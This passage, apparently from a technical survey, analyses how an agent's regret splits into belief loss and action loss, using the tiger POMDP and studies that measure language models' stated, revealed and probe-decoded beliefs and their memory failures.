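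If one part is spoiled, the stamping machine is more likely to be faulty, so the other parts are more likely to be spoiled too. An agent could save memory by ignoring such correlations. The probability that the first two parts are both spoiled is 0.325, but an agent that treats them as independent calculates 0.45² = 0.2025. This large error does no harm because the decision about each part depends only on that part's own probability of being spoiled. That probability is 0.45, and processing the part is worth 4.4, whether or not the agent ignores the correlation.

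For the last two parts, the correct probability that both are spoiled is 0.00625, and the assumption of independence gives 0.005625. With the correct figure, processing them is worth

16 × 0.85625 + 8 × 0.1375 − 2,000 × 0.00625 = 2.3

so the agent should reject them and earn 3.3. With the incorrect figure, processing appears to be worth 3.55, so the agent processes them and loses 1.0. By total variation distance, the harmless error is 196 times as large as the harmful one.

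An agent with room for only one of the correlations should therefore keep the weaker one, even though KL divergence and two other standard distances are all smaller when it keeps the stronger one. Poupart and Boutilier repeated the comparison with 1,000 random starting beliefs. An agent that kept only the correlation between the first two parts chose a worse action in 520 cases, with an average loss of 0.69.

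The direction of a belief error matters as well as its size. Poupart and Boutilier (2001), in *Vector-space Analysis of Belief-state Approximation for POMDPs*, treat the error as a list d of changes in the probability of each state. Let g(s) be the difference in value between two plans in state s. The error changes the agent's estimate of the overall difference by Σₛ d(s) g(s). If this sum is zero, the error can't make the agent switch from one plan to the other. A wrong belief about whether the tiger is asleep is such an error, because it moves probability only between states in which a given action has the same reward.

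Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Finite Reliability Representations*, apply the same reasoning to decide how finely an agent needs to represent its beliefs. They group beliefs so that the value of every action varies by at most ε within a group, then let the agent choose one action for each group. The resulting policy loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) compared with the optimal one, where γ is the discount factor. A nearly certain belief may need much finer detail than a very uncertain one if a small change in it would alter the best action. Their condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. In the last step of the tiger problem, for example, listening is the best action from p = 0.5 to p = 0.90, but the value of opening the likelier door rises from −45 to −1 over that range, so a small ε would require many groups.

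### Errors that last for many steps

A wrong belief can affect every later decision, because the agent computes each new belief from the previous one. But *Value-Directed Sampling Methods for Monitoring POMDPs* (Poupart, Ortiz and Boutilier, 2001) states that the agent loses nothing, now or later, if the same complete plan is best under both the wrong belief and the correct one, and the agent updates correctly from then on. A complete plan specifies what to do after each possible sequence of observations.

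In the three-step tiger problem, the correct starting probability that the tiger is behind the left door is 0.5. An agent that starts at 0.7 has a wrong belief at every step. But two growls on the right still raise its probability for the right door to 0.93, and it follows the best plan of listening twice and opening a door if the growls agree, so its regret is zero. An agent that starts at 0.8 only reaches 0.89 after two growls on the right, so it listens again when it should open a door. This happens with probability 0.3725 and adds 7.7 to its regret each time, for a total expected regret of 2.86.

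General limits are very loose here. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) gives a limit on how much the value of any fixed policy can differ between two starting beliefs. If the payoff at each step is between −1 and 1, the limit is the number of steps times the sum of the absolute differences between the beliefs. In the tiger problem, the total payoff over three steps ranges from −300 to 30, so the limit on belief loss derived above is 2 × 330 × 0.3 = 198 for the agent that starts at 0.8, whose actual loss is 2.86. For the agent that starts at 0.7, the limit is 132 and the actual loss is zero.

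Poupart and Boutilier obtain tighter limits by working out which plans an agent could mistakenly switch to. If each simplification of the belief causes a loss of at most B, and the agent simplifies at every step indefinitely, the total discounted loss is at most B/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With B = 5.5 and γ = 0.95, the limit is 110. Even these limits assume the worst at every step. For one test problem in their 2001 paper, the limit was 8.38, but the average loss from 5,000 random starting beliefs was about 0.05. A large limit is therefore poor evidence that an error is serious, though a small one can show that it is harmless.

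An agent with a wrong model of the world makes new belief errors every time it updates. In *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control*, Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2025) compare an agent that updates with the true model but uses a policy designed for the wrong one with an agent that uses the wrong model for both. They bound the loss in each case, separating the effect of the wrong model from the effect of the wrong beliefs. For example, if an agent assumes its hearing is 0.65 reliable when it is 0.85 reliable, then after two growls from the same door it believes the tiger is there with probability 0.775. With one step left, it listens again and loses 7.7 compared with opening the other door. Correcting only its updating would raise that probability to 0.970, and it would open the other door. Its policy needs no correction at this step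 because the threshold of 0.90 for opening a door doesn't depend on how well the agent hears.

### Measurements on language models

Sun and colleagues tested their split on problems in which they could calculate the correct probability. In each problem, a model sees a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no outcome, and estimates the probability of a positive outcome for a new case. The true probability depends only on how many features are present. For each possible number of features present, the table has 50 past cases, and the share with a positive outcome exactly equals the true probability. The researchers used 49 target probabilities from 0.02 to 0.98 and five random orderings of each table.

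In separate conversations, the model decides whether to label the new case positive under nine pairs of false-positive and false-negative costs, each adding up to 10. The threshold for a positive label is the false-positive cost divided by 10, so the nine pairs give thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. Using several thresholds matters because a wrong belief that is harmless at one can increase the loss at another. The researchers divide each loss by the largest possible loss for that pair of costs, so a regret of 0.02 means 2% of that maximum.

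With no features or only one, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning had no regret at any threshold. Neither did Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning. Differences between models and settings were larger in other cases, as these averages over the nine thresholds show:

| Model and reasoning effort | Features | Regret | Belief loss | Action loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium | 3 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
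| GPT-5.5, none | 3 | 0.029 | 0.007 | 0.022 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, none | 3 | 0.149 | 0.017 | 0.131 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 5 | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| GPT-5.5, none | 5 | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, high | 5 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.002 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, minimal | 5 | 0.045 | 0.011 | 0.034 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high | 5 | 0.016 | 0.026 | −0.010 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, none | 5 | 0.093 | 0.031 | 0.061 |

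For GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, more reasoning greatly reduced action loss, but it did not reduce belief loss with five features. Gemini 3.5 Flash made better decisions than its reported probabilities implied, so its regret alone would understate how inaccurate those probabilities were.

Much of the belief loss may come from the choice of reference. The prompt doesn't specify that only the number of features present matters, so a model could reasonably look for past cases with exactly the same features as the new one and use their share of positive outcomes. With five features, there are ten ways for exactly two to be present, so only about 5 of the 50 relevant cases match exactly. This estimate is noisier than one based on all 50, but it requires no assumption about how the features work.

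When the researchers used the share among exact matches as the correct belief, average regret fell by 18% with three features and 25% with five. For GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning, it fell to about zero in both cases, so that model's apparent errors came mostly from reading an incomplete description differently. Regret rose for some other models, including Qwen 3.6 with five features. A careful statistician who didn't know the rule might choose something between the two estimates, so neither is clearly the fair reference.

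Action loss also has two possible sources. The model may choose badly given its belief, or it may base its choice on a different belief from the one it reports. To separate them, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 its own reported probability and asked it to choose without seeing the table. With medium reasoning, its action then matched the probability every time, compared with 98.4% when it reported and decided in separate conversations. Its small action loss therefore probably came from using different beliefs when reporting and deciding.

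Without reasoning, agreement was 87.0% in separate conversations, 89.9% when the model reported a probability and then decided in the same conversation, and 87.7% when it received only the probability. Seeing the probability made little difference, which suggests that the model had difficulty applying the costs. The researchers note that it may also have failed to adopt the probability it was given. The test covers a single choice and uses the model's own reports. It is a simpler version of belief substitution, in which the agent receives the correct belief.

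### Training one part at a time

If belief and action were separate components, improving one should reduce its share of the loss and leave the other's unchanged. Sun and colleagues tested this by training four versions of Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more of a chosen reward. They rewarded the first version for accurate beliefs, the second for good decisions, and the third for both, but on different examples. The fourth version reported a belief and then chose an action, and they rewarded it both for the belief's accuracy and for choosing the action that the belief implied.

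The three tasks involved the tables of past cases, hail forecasts from weather descriptions, and decisions about patients from clinical notes. The hail forecasts show the contrasts most clearly. The figures are changes from the untrained model, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Reward for | When the model decides | Regret | Belief loss | Action loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | In a separate conversation | −0.024 | −0.125 | +0.101 |
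| Beliefs | After its report | −0.111 | −0.125 | +0.014 |
| Decisions | In a separate conversation | −0.184 | −0.020 | −0.165 |
| Decisions | After its report | −0.032 | −0.020 | −0.013 |
| Both, on different examples | In a separate conversation | −0.159 | −0.136 | −0.023 |
| Both, on different examples | After its report | −0.123 | −0.136 | +0.012 |
| Beliefs, and actions that match them | In a separate conversation | −0.008 | −0.136 | +0.128 |
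| Beliefs, and actions that match them | After its report | −0.122 | −0.136 | +0.013 |

Training on beliefs made the model's reports much more accurate, but its decisions improved little unless its report was still in the conversation. Most of the 0.101 rise in action loss could have occurred without the model becoming worse at choosing actions. If training changes only the reports and leaves every action unchanged, regret stays the same, so any fall in belief loss appears as an equal rise in action loss.

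Training on decisions had the opposite effect. It reduced regret by 0.184 but improved the reported beliefs little, and most of the gain disappeared when the model had to report a belief first. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model learned a shortcut from the evidence to the action without forming an explicit belief. It may instead have formed better beliefs that it couldn't put into numbers, and we can't tell which from the reports alone. On the clinical notes, the same training reduced regret by 0.180 in separate conversations and by 0.073 when the model reported a belief first.

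Rewarding both beliefs and decisions, on different examples, worked well in either format. Rewarding actions that match the report worked only when the model could see the report, as it could during training. Some of the gains carried over to new decisions. In a version of the clinical task with a third option, deferring, Qwen3-8B's regret in separate conversations fell by 0.123 after training on decisions, 0.120 after training on both, and 0.036 after training on beliefs.

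In a repeat of the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, training on beliefs alone reduced belief loss in the hail forecasts but increased regret, even when the model's report was visible to it. Training on both reduced regret whether or not the report was visible.

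## Finding out what the agent believes

Splitting regret into belief loss and action loss requires measuring the agent's belief, and different measurements can give opposite diagnoses. Suppose an agent opens a door after one growl. When asked, it gives a probability of 0.85 that the door is safe, but its choices at other penalties imply that it believes 0.95. All of its regret counts as action loss if we use the stated probability, and as belief loss if we use the implied one.

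Researchers measure an agent's beliefs in three ways. A stated belief is the probability the agent gives when asked. A revealed belief is the probability that best explains its choices as the payoffs vary. A decoded belief is a prediction of the environment's hidden state computed from the agent's activations, the numbers inside a neural network as it processes its input.

### Asking the agent

The simplest method is to ask the agent to state a probability. With a language model, a researcher can also list the possible answers as lettered options and read the probability the model assigns to each letter. Models tend to favour certain positions in a list, so *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) repeats each question with the options rotated until every answer has been in every position.

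A question about the agent's beliefs must describe the same situation as the request for an action. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) had Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and Mistral-Nemo-12B play five small card, dice and board games, and asked for each action and each belief separately. Between 39% and 53% of the models' actions were best responses to their stated beliefs, compared with 36% to 38% for random choices. But the belief question assumed an opponent with no weaknesses to exploit, while the action question did not describe the opponent, so the models may have had a different opponent in mind for each question. The belief question also explained how to update beliefs in three steps, so the answers partly measure how well the models follow instructions.

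Economists often pay people for accurate reports using a proper scoring rule, under which honesty has the highest expected reward. For example, suppose the agent reports r and receives 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it does not. If its belief is p, its expected reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

which is highest when r = p. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, avoid this method for language models because it assumes that the model wants the reward, and a promise of payment in a prompt may not be credible. Researchers can make the reward real by training the model on it, but training may change the beliefs they wanted to measure.

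Yamin and colleagues instead test whether the agent's choices could be based on the belief it states. If they are, the choices should contain no information about the hidden state beyond what the report gives. Suppose an agent in the tiger problem always reports 0.5 but usually opens the safe door. Its choices then predict the tiger's location better than its reports do, so it has information that it isn't reporting. An agent that reports and acts at random would pass this test, so the researchers also test whether choices shift consistently as the reported probability rises. Neither test requires knowing what the agent values. On medical diagnosis tasks in four settings, models' choices contained information missing from their reports, but the amount was small for the strongest models.

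### Varying the payoffs

A revealed belief requires no question about probability. In the last step of the tiger problem, let L be the penalty for meeting the tiger. Opening the likelier door is better than listening if

10p − L(1 − p) > −1

so an agent with belief p should switch from opening to listening when L reaches (10p + 1) ÷ (1 − p). An agent that believes 0.85 switches at a penalty of about 63, and one that believes 0.95 switches at 210. The researcher repeats the choice with different penalties, finds the switch, and solves for p.

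This method assumes that the agent cares about the payoffs exactly as described. If an agent's belief is 0.85 but it gives the penalty double weight, it switches at about 32, and the researcher wrongly infers a belief of 0.74. The researcher can partly check this assumption by varying how the decision is described as well as the payoffs.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. Some of the decision questions gave equivalent instructions in different forms, such as acting if the probability is above one third, treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or considering a bet at 2:1 odds. Smolin and Wilder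 then tested whether a single number per case, inferred from some of the answers, could predict the rest.

For the most capable models, the revealed belief predicted decisions well, ranking cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. These models' stated probabilities were also good measurements of the revealed belief. Weaker models' answers often rose and fell together across the cases, but their decisions did not reliably follow the thresholds they were given, so their revealed beliefs may rank cases correctly and still have the wrong values. Smolin and Wilder also found that beliefs changed as models reasoned, so a measurement taken before the reasoning may not match the belief behind the final choice.

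*Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) found that the beliefs EXAONE Deep 32B stated closely matched those revealed by its choices. The model received a starting probability that a car was good and a new signal, stated its updated belief, and then decided whether to buy. It overwhelmingly bought when its stated belief was above 0.5 and declined otherwise. The researchers also offered it, at various prices, a payoff of 1 if the car was good. It usually accepted when the price was below its stated belief and refused when the price was above it.

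These results may differ from Kingston and colleagues' because of the tasks as much as the models. EXAONE only had to compare its belief with one number, whereas a best response in poker depends on several later moves. EXAONE also stated its belief before choosing. If that statement was in its context when it chose, the match between belief and choice shows that it can act on a stated probability, but not that it would have used the same probability if it hadn't been asked for one.

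### Training a probe

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict the environment's hidden state from an agent's activations. They record activations over many episodes, label each set with the true hidden state, fit the probe on some episodes and test it on the others. Training the probe does not change the agent. Most researchers use a linear probe, which predicts from a weighted sum of the activations, because a more powerful probe might compute the hidden state even if the agent had not.

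Even a linear probe can do this if the task is easy. In the tiger problem, the logarithm of the odds that the tiger is on the left is

1.73 × (growls on the left − growls on the right)

where 1.73 is the natural logarithm of 0.85/0.15. If the activations merely contain a record of each growl, a linear probe can compute the correct belief from them, though the agent may never have combined the growls. The necessary control is a second probe of the same kind trained on the raw inputs. Only if the first does clearly better is there evidence that the agent did some of the inference.

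The labels can also hide an agent's mistakes. Suppose an agent overreacts to every growl, so that its activations after one growl represent a belief of 0.99. The tiger is really on that side 85% of the time, so a probe trained on the tiger's true positions learns to map those activations to 0.85, and it outputs the correct belief even though the agent's own belief is wrong. Yamin and colleagues cite outside labels as a reason to be cautious about treating a probe's output as the model's own belief. Outside labels also make it less fair to compare the probe's output with the model's stated beliefs, because the model isn't trained on those labels before it answers. A fairer comparison would use the same labels to correct the stated probabilities for any consistent bias.

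### Scoring a belief against a Bayes filter

Calibration is the easiest property to check because it only requires comparing the agent's probabilities with outcomes. Beliefs are calibrated if, for example, events to which the agent gives a probability of 0.85 happen 85% of the time. However, an agent that always gives each door a probability of 0.5 in the tiger problem is calibrated, because the tiger is behind each door half the time. To detect that the agent ignores the growls, the researcher has to compare its belief at each step with the one a Bayes filter computes.

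KL divergence is a common measure of that difference, but it becomes infinite if the agent gives zero probability to a state that has nonzero probability under the filter. Kingston and colleagues therefore use total variation distance, which never exceeds 1. They also compare the results with simple baselines. Their models' stated beliefs were on average 0.25 to 0.29 away from the correct ones. Giving every state equal probability would have produced a distance of about 0.35, so the models seem to have learned something. But keeping the correct starting belief and ignoring all later evidence would have produced a distance of only 0.17 to 0.23. The correct beliefs here assume that the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy. Three of the four opponents did not, although the belief question did include an instruction to assume a strong opponent.

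A distance doesn't show what kind of mistake the agent made. For that, it helps to write Bayes' rule in terms of log-odds, the logarithms of the odds:

log-odds after = α × log-odds before + β × log-likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. A Bayes filter has α = β = 1. If α is below 1, the agent neglects base rates, meaning that it gives too little weight to how likely each state was beforehand. If β is below 1, it under-reacts to evidence, and if β is above 1, it overreacts. These are the values of β for an agent that starts at 0.5 and hears one growl on the left:

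| New belief that the tiger is on the left | Change in log-odds | β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| 0.85 | 1.73 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.65 |

A single reported belief isn't always enough to identify the agent's mistake. Suppose the tiger starts on the left with probability 0.9 and the agent hears a growl on the right. The correct probability that the tiger is on the right is then 0.39. An agent that says 0.85 may have ignored the starting probability (α = 0), or it may have used it correctly and given the growl 2.27 times its correct weight. To tell these two errors apart, the researcher has to vary the starting probability and the evidence separately.

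*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, the correlation between an agent's changes in log-odds and the correct changes. The coefficient tended to be higher for larger and more capable models. Changes can correlate highly with the correct ones and still be the wrong size, so researchers should also report the slope, which corresponds to β. Neither measure detects a wrong starting belief, because both use only changes.

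### How language models update their beliefs

Language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update beliefs within a prompt, according to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026). The direction of the error varies. In Arghal and colleagues' experiments, EXAONE underreacted to signals that agreed with its starting belief and overreacted to signals that contradicted it. A single value of β would average these errors and could make the model look almost correct.

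Samanta and colleagues tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In their simplest task, a model gets the results of up to 100 flips of a biased coin. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads on the next flip is (heads + 1) ÷ (flips + 2), or 0.75 after 8 heads in 10 flips. Smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger models' estimates often moved too far towards 0 or 1.

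Some of this apparent overreaction may come from how the researchers measure belief rather than from an error in the belief itself. They prompt the model to predict the next flip and treat the probability it assigns to the answer "heads" as its belief. After 8 heads in 10 flips, "heads" is the best prediction, so a model confident in that answer may assign it a probability of 0.99 even if it estimates the chance of heads at only 0.75. Asking the model for the chance of heads as a percentage would help separate these explanations.

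In another task, models had to use 50 ratings to work out which of four types a film viewer belonged to, then predict the viewer's rating of another film. Llama 70B's beliefs about the type were closer to the correct ones than Llama 3B's, with an average total variation distance of 0.45 compared with 0.61. But its predicted ratings were further from the correct distribution, at 0.53 compared with 0.28. Confidence in the best answer could again explain part of this difference. The reference also had an advantage because it used each type's full distribution of ratings, while the models saw only averages.

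Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, studied Llama-3.1-70B in two-player poker. They compared 1,084 of its beliefs about the opponent's hand with two Bayesian references. One uses only the cards, and the other also uses what the opponent's actions suggest. If the model learned from the opponent's actions, its beliefs should be closer to the second. They were closer to the first, by a statistically clear but very small 0.014 on the Jensen–Shannon distance, a relative of KL divergence that is always finite.

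The other results point to larger errors. Llama gave "trash" hands a probability of 17% when the correct figure was 66%, which Ilanyan and Jain describe as severe neglect of base rates. Its updates were three to six times too large and almost uncorrelated with the strength of the evidence (about 0.06). Correcting their average size would therefore help little, since the model would still react about equally to strong and weak evidence.

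### Decoded beliefs in three games

The most detailed comparison of stated and decoded beliefs is by Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* They studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20B in three kinds of game:

- In repeated matrix games, the model and an opponent each choose A or B, and a table gives the payoffs. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer from earlier rounds.
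- In a larger version of Kuhn poker, three players each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds.
- In The Chameleon, all but one of four players know a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and the players then vote on who doesn't know the word.

The researchers recorded activations from one layer of the network at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose its action. They trained linear probes on 65% of the games, used 15% to choose settings such as the layer, and tested on the remaining 20%. To get the model's stated beliefs, they gave it the same information and asked it directly about the hidden fact.

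Decoded beliefs were more accurate than stated ones in four of five comparisons: the opponent's strategy in the matrix games, the equilibrium of those games, an opponent's card in poker, and the identity of the chameleon. A player can calculate the equilibrium from the payoffs, so it is not really hidden. The exception among the five was the secret word. The researchers could not train an ordinary probe for it, so they compared the activations with the model's internal representation of each candidate word.

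The result held when they changed the action labels, reordered the prompt or presented the games as business situations. They also trained a linear predictor on the raw history and payoffs given to Llama. This predictor was close to chance at predicting the equilibrium. The probe did much better, so Llama had evidently done some of the calculation. The predictor was almost as good as the probe at predicting the opponent's strategy.

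Decoded beliefs became less accurate as the inference became more complex. When the opponent was one of two types, each with a stated probability of playing A, probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time. When those probabilities also depended on the colour of the round, accuracy fell below 65%. A more powerful, nonlinear probe showed a similar decline. The opponent's type was hardest to decode from Llama in a third version, where the types differed only in their payoffs, yet the model chose the best action 94% of the time. It may have responded directly to the opponent's past actions without working out the type, just as an agent can solve the tiger problem by counting growls.

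Belief updating also worsened over time. For decoded beliefs, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix games and by the third turn of poker and The Chameleon. Llama's decoded beliefs in the matrix games initially changed by about the right amount, then by too little. Stated beliefs also drifted, so the probes probably don't explain all of the decline. The "correct" updates are less certain in poker and The Chameleon because the researchers used the language model's own probabilities to estimate how likely each action or clue was.

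To test whether the models used the decoded beliefs, the researchers shifted the activations in the direction the probe had learned. They checked whether the model's choices moved towards those it made when the belief was true. This happened in about 70% of matrix games, compared with 50% by chance. It happened only about half the time for gpt-oss-20B in poker, and at about chance level in The Chameleon.

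They also calculated what the models would have earned in the matrix games by acting optimally on their decoded beliefs. Expected payoffs would have been higher in about 95% of games. For Llama, this would have closed 96.2% of the payoff gap between its own play and the best response to the opponent's true strategy. Belief loss therefore accounted for only 3.8% of the gap, and action loss for the rest. Some of that 3.8% was unavoidable, since no player can know the opponent's exact strategy from a few rounds.

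One cause of the action loss was a preference for the letter A. When the best action was A, the model often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when the best action was B, the model gave it a much lower probability. After the researchers swapped the labels, the model still favored whichever action was labeled A. Writing the decoded belief in the prompt reduced this bias but did not consistently raise payoffs.

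The researchers could measure only stated beliefs for models without accessible activations. If GPT-5.4 mini had acted optimally on its stated beliefs, its expected payoff would have been higher in 8.5% of two-action games and 28.1% of three-action games. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, generally stated more accurate beliefs, and their belief updating worsened more slowly.

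### Could the agent have used a decoded belief?

Sobotka and colleagues define an internal belief as the most accurate estimate that a linear probe can extract from the activations when the model chooses. They do not assume that the model uses this estimate, but they argue that it could. Each component of these networks begins by taking weighted sums of the activations, as a linear probe does, so the next component could read the estimate directly.

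However, the probe learned its weights from many games labelled with the right answers, while the model's weights are fixed. If none of the model's components gives the activations suitable weights, the model can't use the information without further training. The argument shows that a network of this kind can access the information, but not that this particular network could have acted on it.

The 95% result has a similar limitation. It concerns the opponent's strategy, which the linear predictor could estimate from the raw history almost as well as the probe could from the activations. Acting on the predictor's estimates would probably also have beaten the model in most games, even though the predictor uses nothing the model computed. The result is therefore good evidence that the models played badly given the information in their prompts, but weaker evidence that they had already formed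 an accurate belief and failed to act on it.

Stated beliefs avoid this problem because the model produces them without a trained probe. Sobotka and colleagues found that acting on stated beliefs would also have improved the three models' play. But asking a model what it believes may prompt a calculation that it doesn't make when asked only for a move. If so, the model could have formed the belief but hadn't when it chose its move, and asking it to estimate the opponent's strategy before each move might help more than training it to act on beliefs.

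Shifting the activations tests more directly whether the model uses its belief, but the weak effect has two possible explanations. The model may make little use of its belief, or it may use a more complex representation that the probe captures only in part. Sobotka and colleagues regard both as failures to turn available information into good actions. The difference still matters when dividing the loss between belief and action, because if the model acts on a different and less accurate representation, some of the loss assigned to action comes from the belief it used.

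## Testing whether memory is at fault

An agent can reason perfectly from what it remembers and still have a wrong belief. Suppose an agent in the tiger problem hears a growl on the right, then two on the left, and has one step remaining. The first two growls cancel out, so the correct probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.85, and the agent should listen. An agent that has lost the first growl and updates only on the last two puts that probability at 0.970. It opens the right-hand door, and its expected reward is 5.5 lower than if it had listened.

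If this agent reports its belief, the whole 5.5 counts as belief loss. The error also looks just like overreaction, because an agent that remembers all three growls but gives each one twice its correct weight (β = 2) also arrives at 0.970.

Changing the order of the growls distinguishes the two agents. After left, left, right, the correct belief is again 0.85, because the tiger doesn't move between growls. The overreacting agent again believes 0.970, but the forgetful agent remembers one growl on each side and believes 0.5. This test works only if the hidden state stays fixed, because the order of observations can affect a Bayes filter's result when the state changes between them.

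### Not stored, not retrieved or not used

Many language model agents keep records outside the model, in a database or a file of notes, and copy parts of them into the prompt when needed. Such an agent may have failed to store the first growl, stored it but not retrieved it, or had it in the prompt but not used it.

*MemFail* (2026) gives an example of failed retrieval. The agent learns that Amara writes postcards to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. When asked whether she would write one from a distant resort, the agent answers "maybe". The hometown condition was in the memory store, but the retrieved entries mentioned only "certain visits to places".

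*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) locates memory faults by repairing the memory system in stages. The agent first runs as usual. In a second run, a perfect search retrieves whatever relevant material the agent stored, and the improvement over the first run measures the loss from retrieval. In a third, the relevant parts of the original history go directly into the prompt, and the improvement over the second run measures the loss from storage. Any errors that remain in the third run occur even though the prompt contains the relevant history.

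*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) applies similar repairs to two kinds of memory. In the first, which stores pieces of the original text and searches them, retrieval accounted for 0.364 of the average loss of 0.450, or 81%. In the second, which consists of notes the model writes itself, retrieval accounted for only 6% of the loss. Better search would therefore help the first kind much more than the second, whose notes often lacked the evidence or had it in an unusable form.

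The order of the repairs affects the result. If a fact is missing from the store and the agent's search would have missed it even if it were there, perfect search alone changes nothing, so the whole loss counts as a storage fault. The last category also includes errors on questions that are hard even with the right evidence.

Sorting wrong answers by cause is less reliable than testing repairs. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) defines a retrieval failure as the system not surfacing enough information, and a utilization failure as a wrong answer even though at least one relevant entry was retrieved. If a question needs two facts and only one reaches the model, a wrong answer fits both definitions.

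### Varying the age and form of the evidence

When an agent has no separate store to repair, a researcher can keep the evidence the same and vary how long ago it arrived. In the tiger problem, the researcher could add silent steps between the growls and the final decision. The correct belief stays the same, so if the agent does well with fresh growls and badly with old ones, memory is the likely cause. The extra steps also make the record longer and more distracting, so a second version of the test should keep the record's length constant and vary where the growls appear in it.

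The researcher can also stop the agent just before a decision and change the form in which it receives its past. After growls on the right, left and left, the options are:

| What the agent receives | Belief in "left" that this supports | What a poor choice suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.85 | Any fault, including trouble finding evidence in a long record |
| Last two growls | 0.970 | The decision depends on older evidence |
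| The agent's own summary | Depends on the summary | An omission in the summary, or a later fault |
| A correct summary: two growls on the left, one on the right | 0.85 | A fault in updating or choosing |

The difference between the last two rows shows how much poor summarising lowers the agent's performance. If the agent does better with the correct summary than with the full history, it had the evidence but could not use it in its original form. The correct summary should list the growls but not the probability, because giving the agent 0.85 would also correct any error in how it updates its beliefs.

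A shorter record takes less processing and contains less to distract the agent. An agent may therefore do better with a recent window than with its full history, even though the window contains less evidence. Padding the shorter versions with irrelevant text makes the lengths equal, but the padding can also distract the agent.

### Needing memory and needing to assign credit

Agents that learn by trial and error may also fail to use old evidence because they never learned that it was worth collecting or keeping. To learn this, an agent has to connect a reward with an action it took much earlier, which researchers call credit assignment. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) separates the need for credit assignment from the need for memory. It defines a policy's memory length as the number of recent steps its actions depend on, and its credit assignment length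 as the number of steps it takes for the total reward from the best action to overtake the total from every worse action.

In the three-step tiger problem, the best policy has to remember two growls, but its credit assignment length is only 1, because the best action at each step also has the highest immediate expected reward. With four steps, the best action no longer always has the highest immediate expected reward. After two agreeing growls, with two steps left, opening a door gives an expected reward of 6.7 immediately but leaves a last step worth −1, for a total of 5.7. Listening gives a reward of −1 but lets the agent open a door after a third agreeing growl, for an expected total of 6.6. The credit assignment length is therefore 2.

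Ni and colleagues tested the two needs with a T-shaped maze. A cue at one end of a corridor tells the agent which way to turn at the other end. In the passive version, the agent starts at the cue and must remember it, and is penalized immediately for any delay along the corridor. In the active version, the cue is one step behind the start, so the agent must first step backwards to read it, a move that helps only at the final turn. In both versions, the best policy earns 1, while the best policy without memory guesses the turn and earns 0.5 on average.

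In the passive maze, agents built on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, remembered the cue for up to 1,500 steps. Agents built on LSTMs, an older type of network, began to fail at 250 steps and earned less than 0.5. Forgetting the cue can't fully explain such a low score, because a policy with no memory can earn 0.5. In the active maze, both kinds of agent failed at 250 steps. Ni and colleagues attributed the transformer agents' failure to credit assignment, because these agents had remembered the cue for much longer in the passive maze and their scores showed that they reached the junction. These were small networks, and the step counts don't carry over to current language models.

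Another of their tasks shows how total reward can hide a memory failure. The agent sees a colour, collects apples for a while, then has to go to the square of that colour. In long episodes, transformer agents earned much more than LSTM agents because they collected more apples. But they reached the right square only about a third of the time, no better than guessing.

*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) cites these results as evidence that the span of an agent's memory can differ from the delay over which it learns from rewards. *HiMPO* (2026) describes a related difficulty for language model agents that learn to rewrite their own memories. When such an agent fails, the final reward is the same whether its memory dropped a key fact or a search tool never returned it. *Learning What to Remember* (2026) instead credits each rewrite with its effect on the rest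 of the run, excluding the benefit of what was already in memory. A similar method could also measure the reward lost through a bad rewrite.

### Checking that memory can help

A low score is evidence of poor memory only if better memory could raise it. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo et al., 2025) calls a task memory-improvable if agents with more information about the state do better than agents with less, other factors being roughly equal. The floor is the score of an agent without memory, and the ceiling is the score of an agent with either a perfect record of past observations or the full hidden state.

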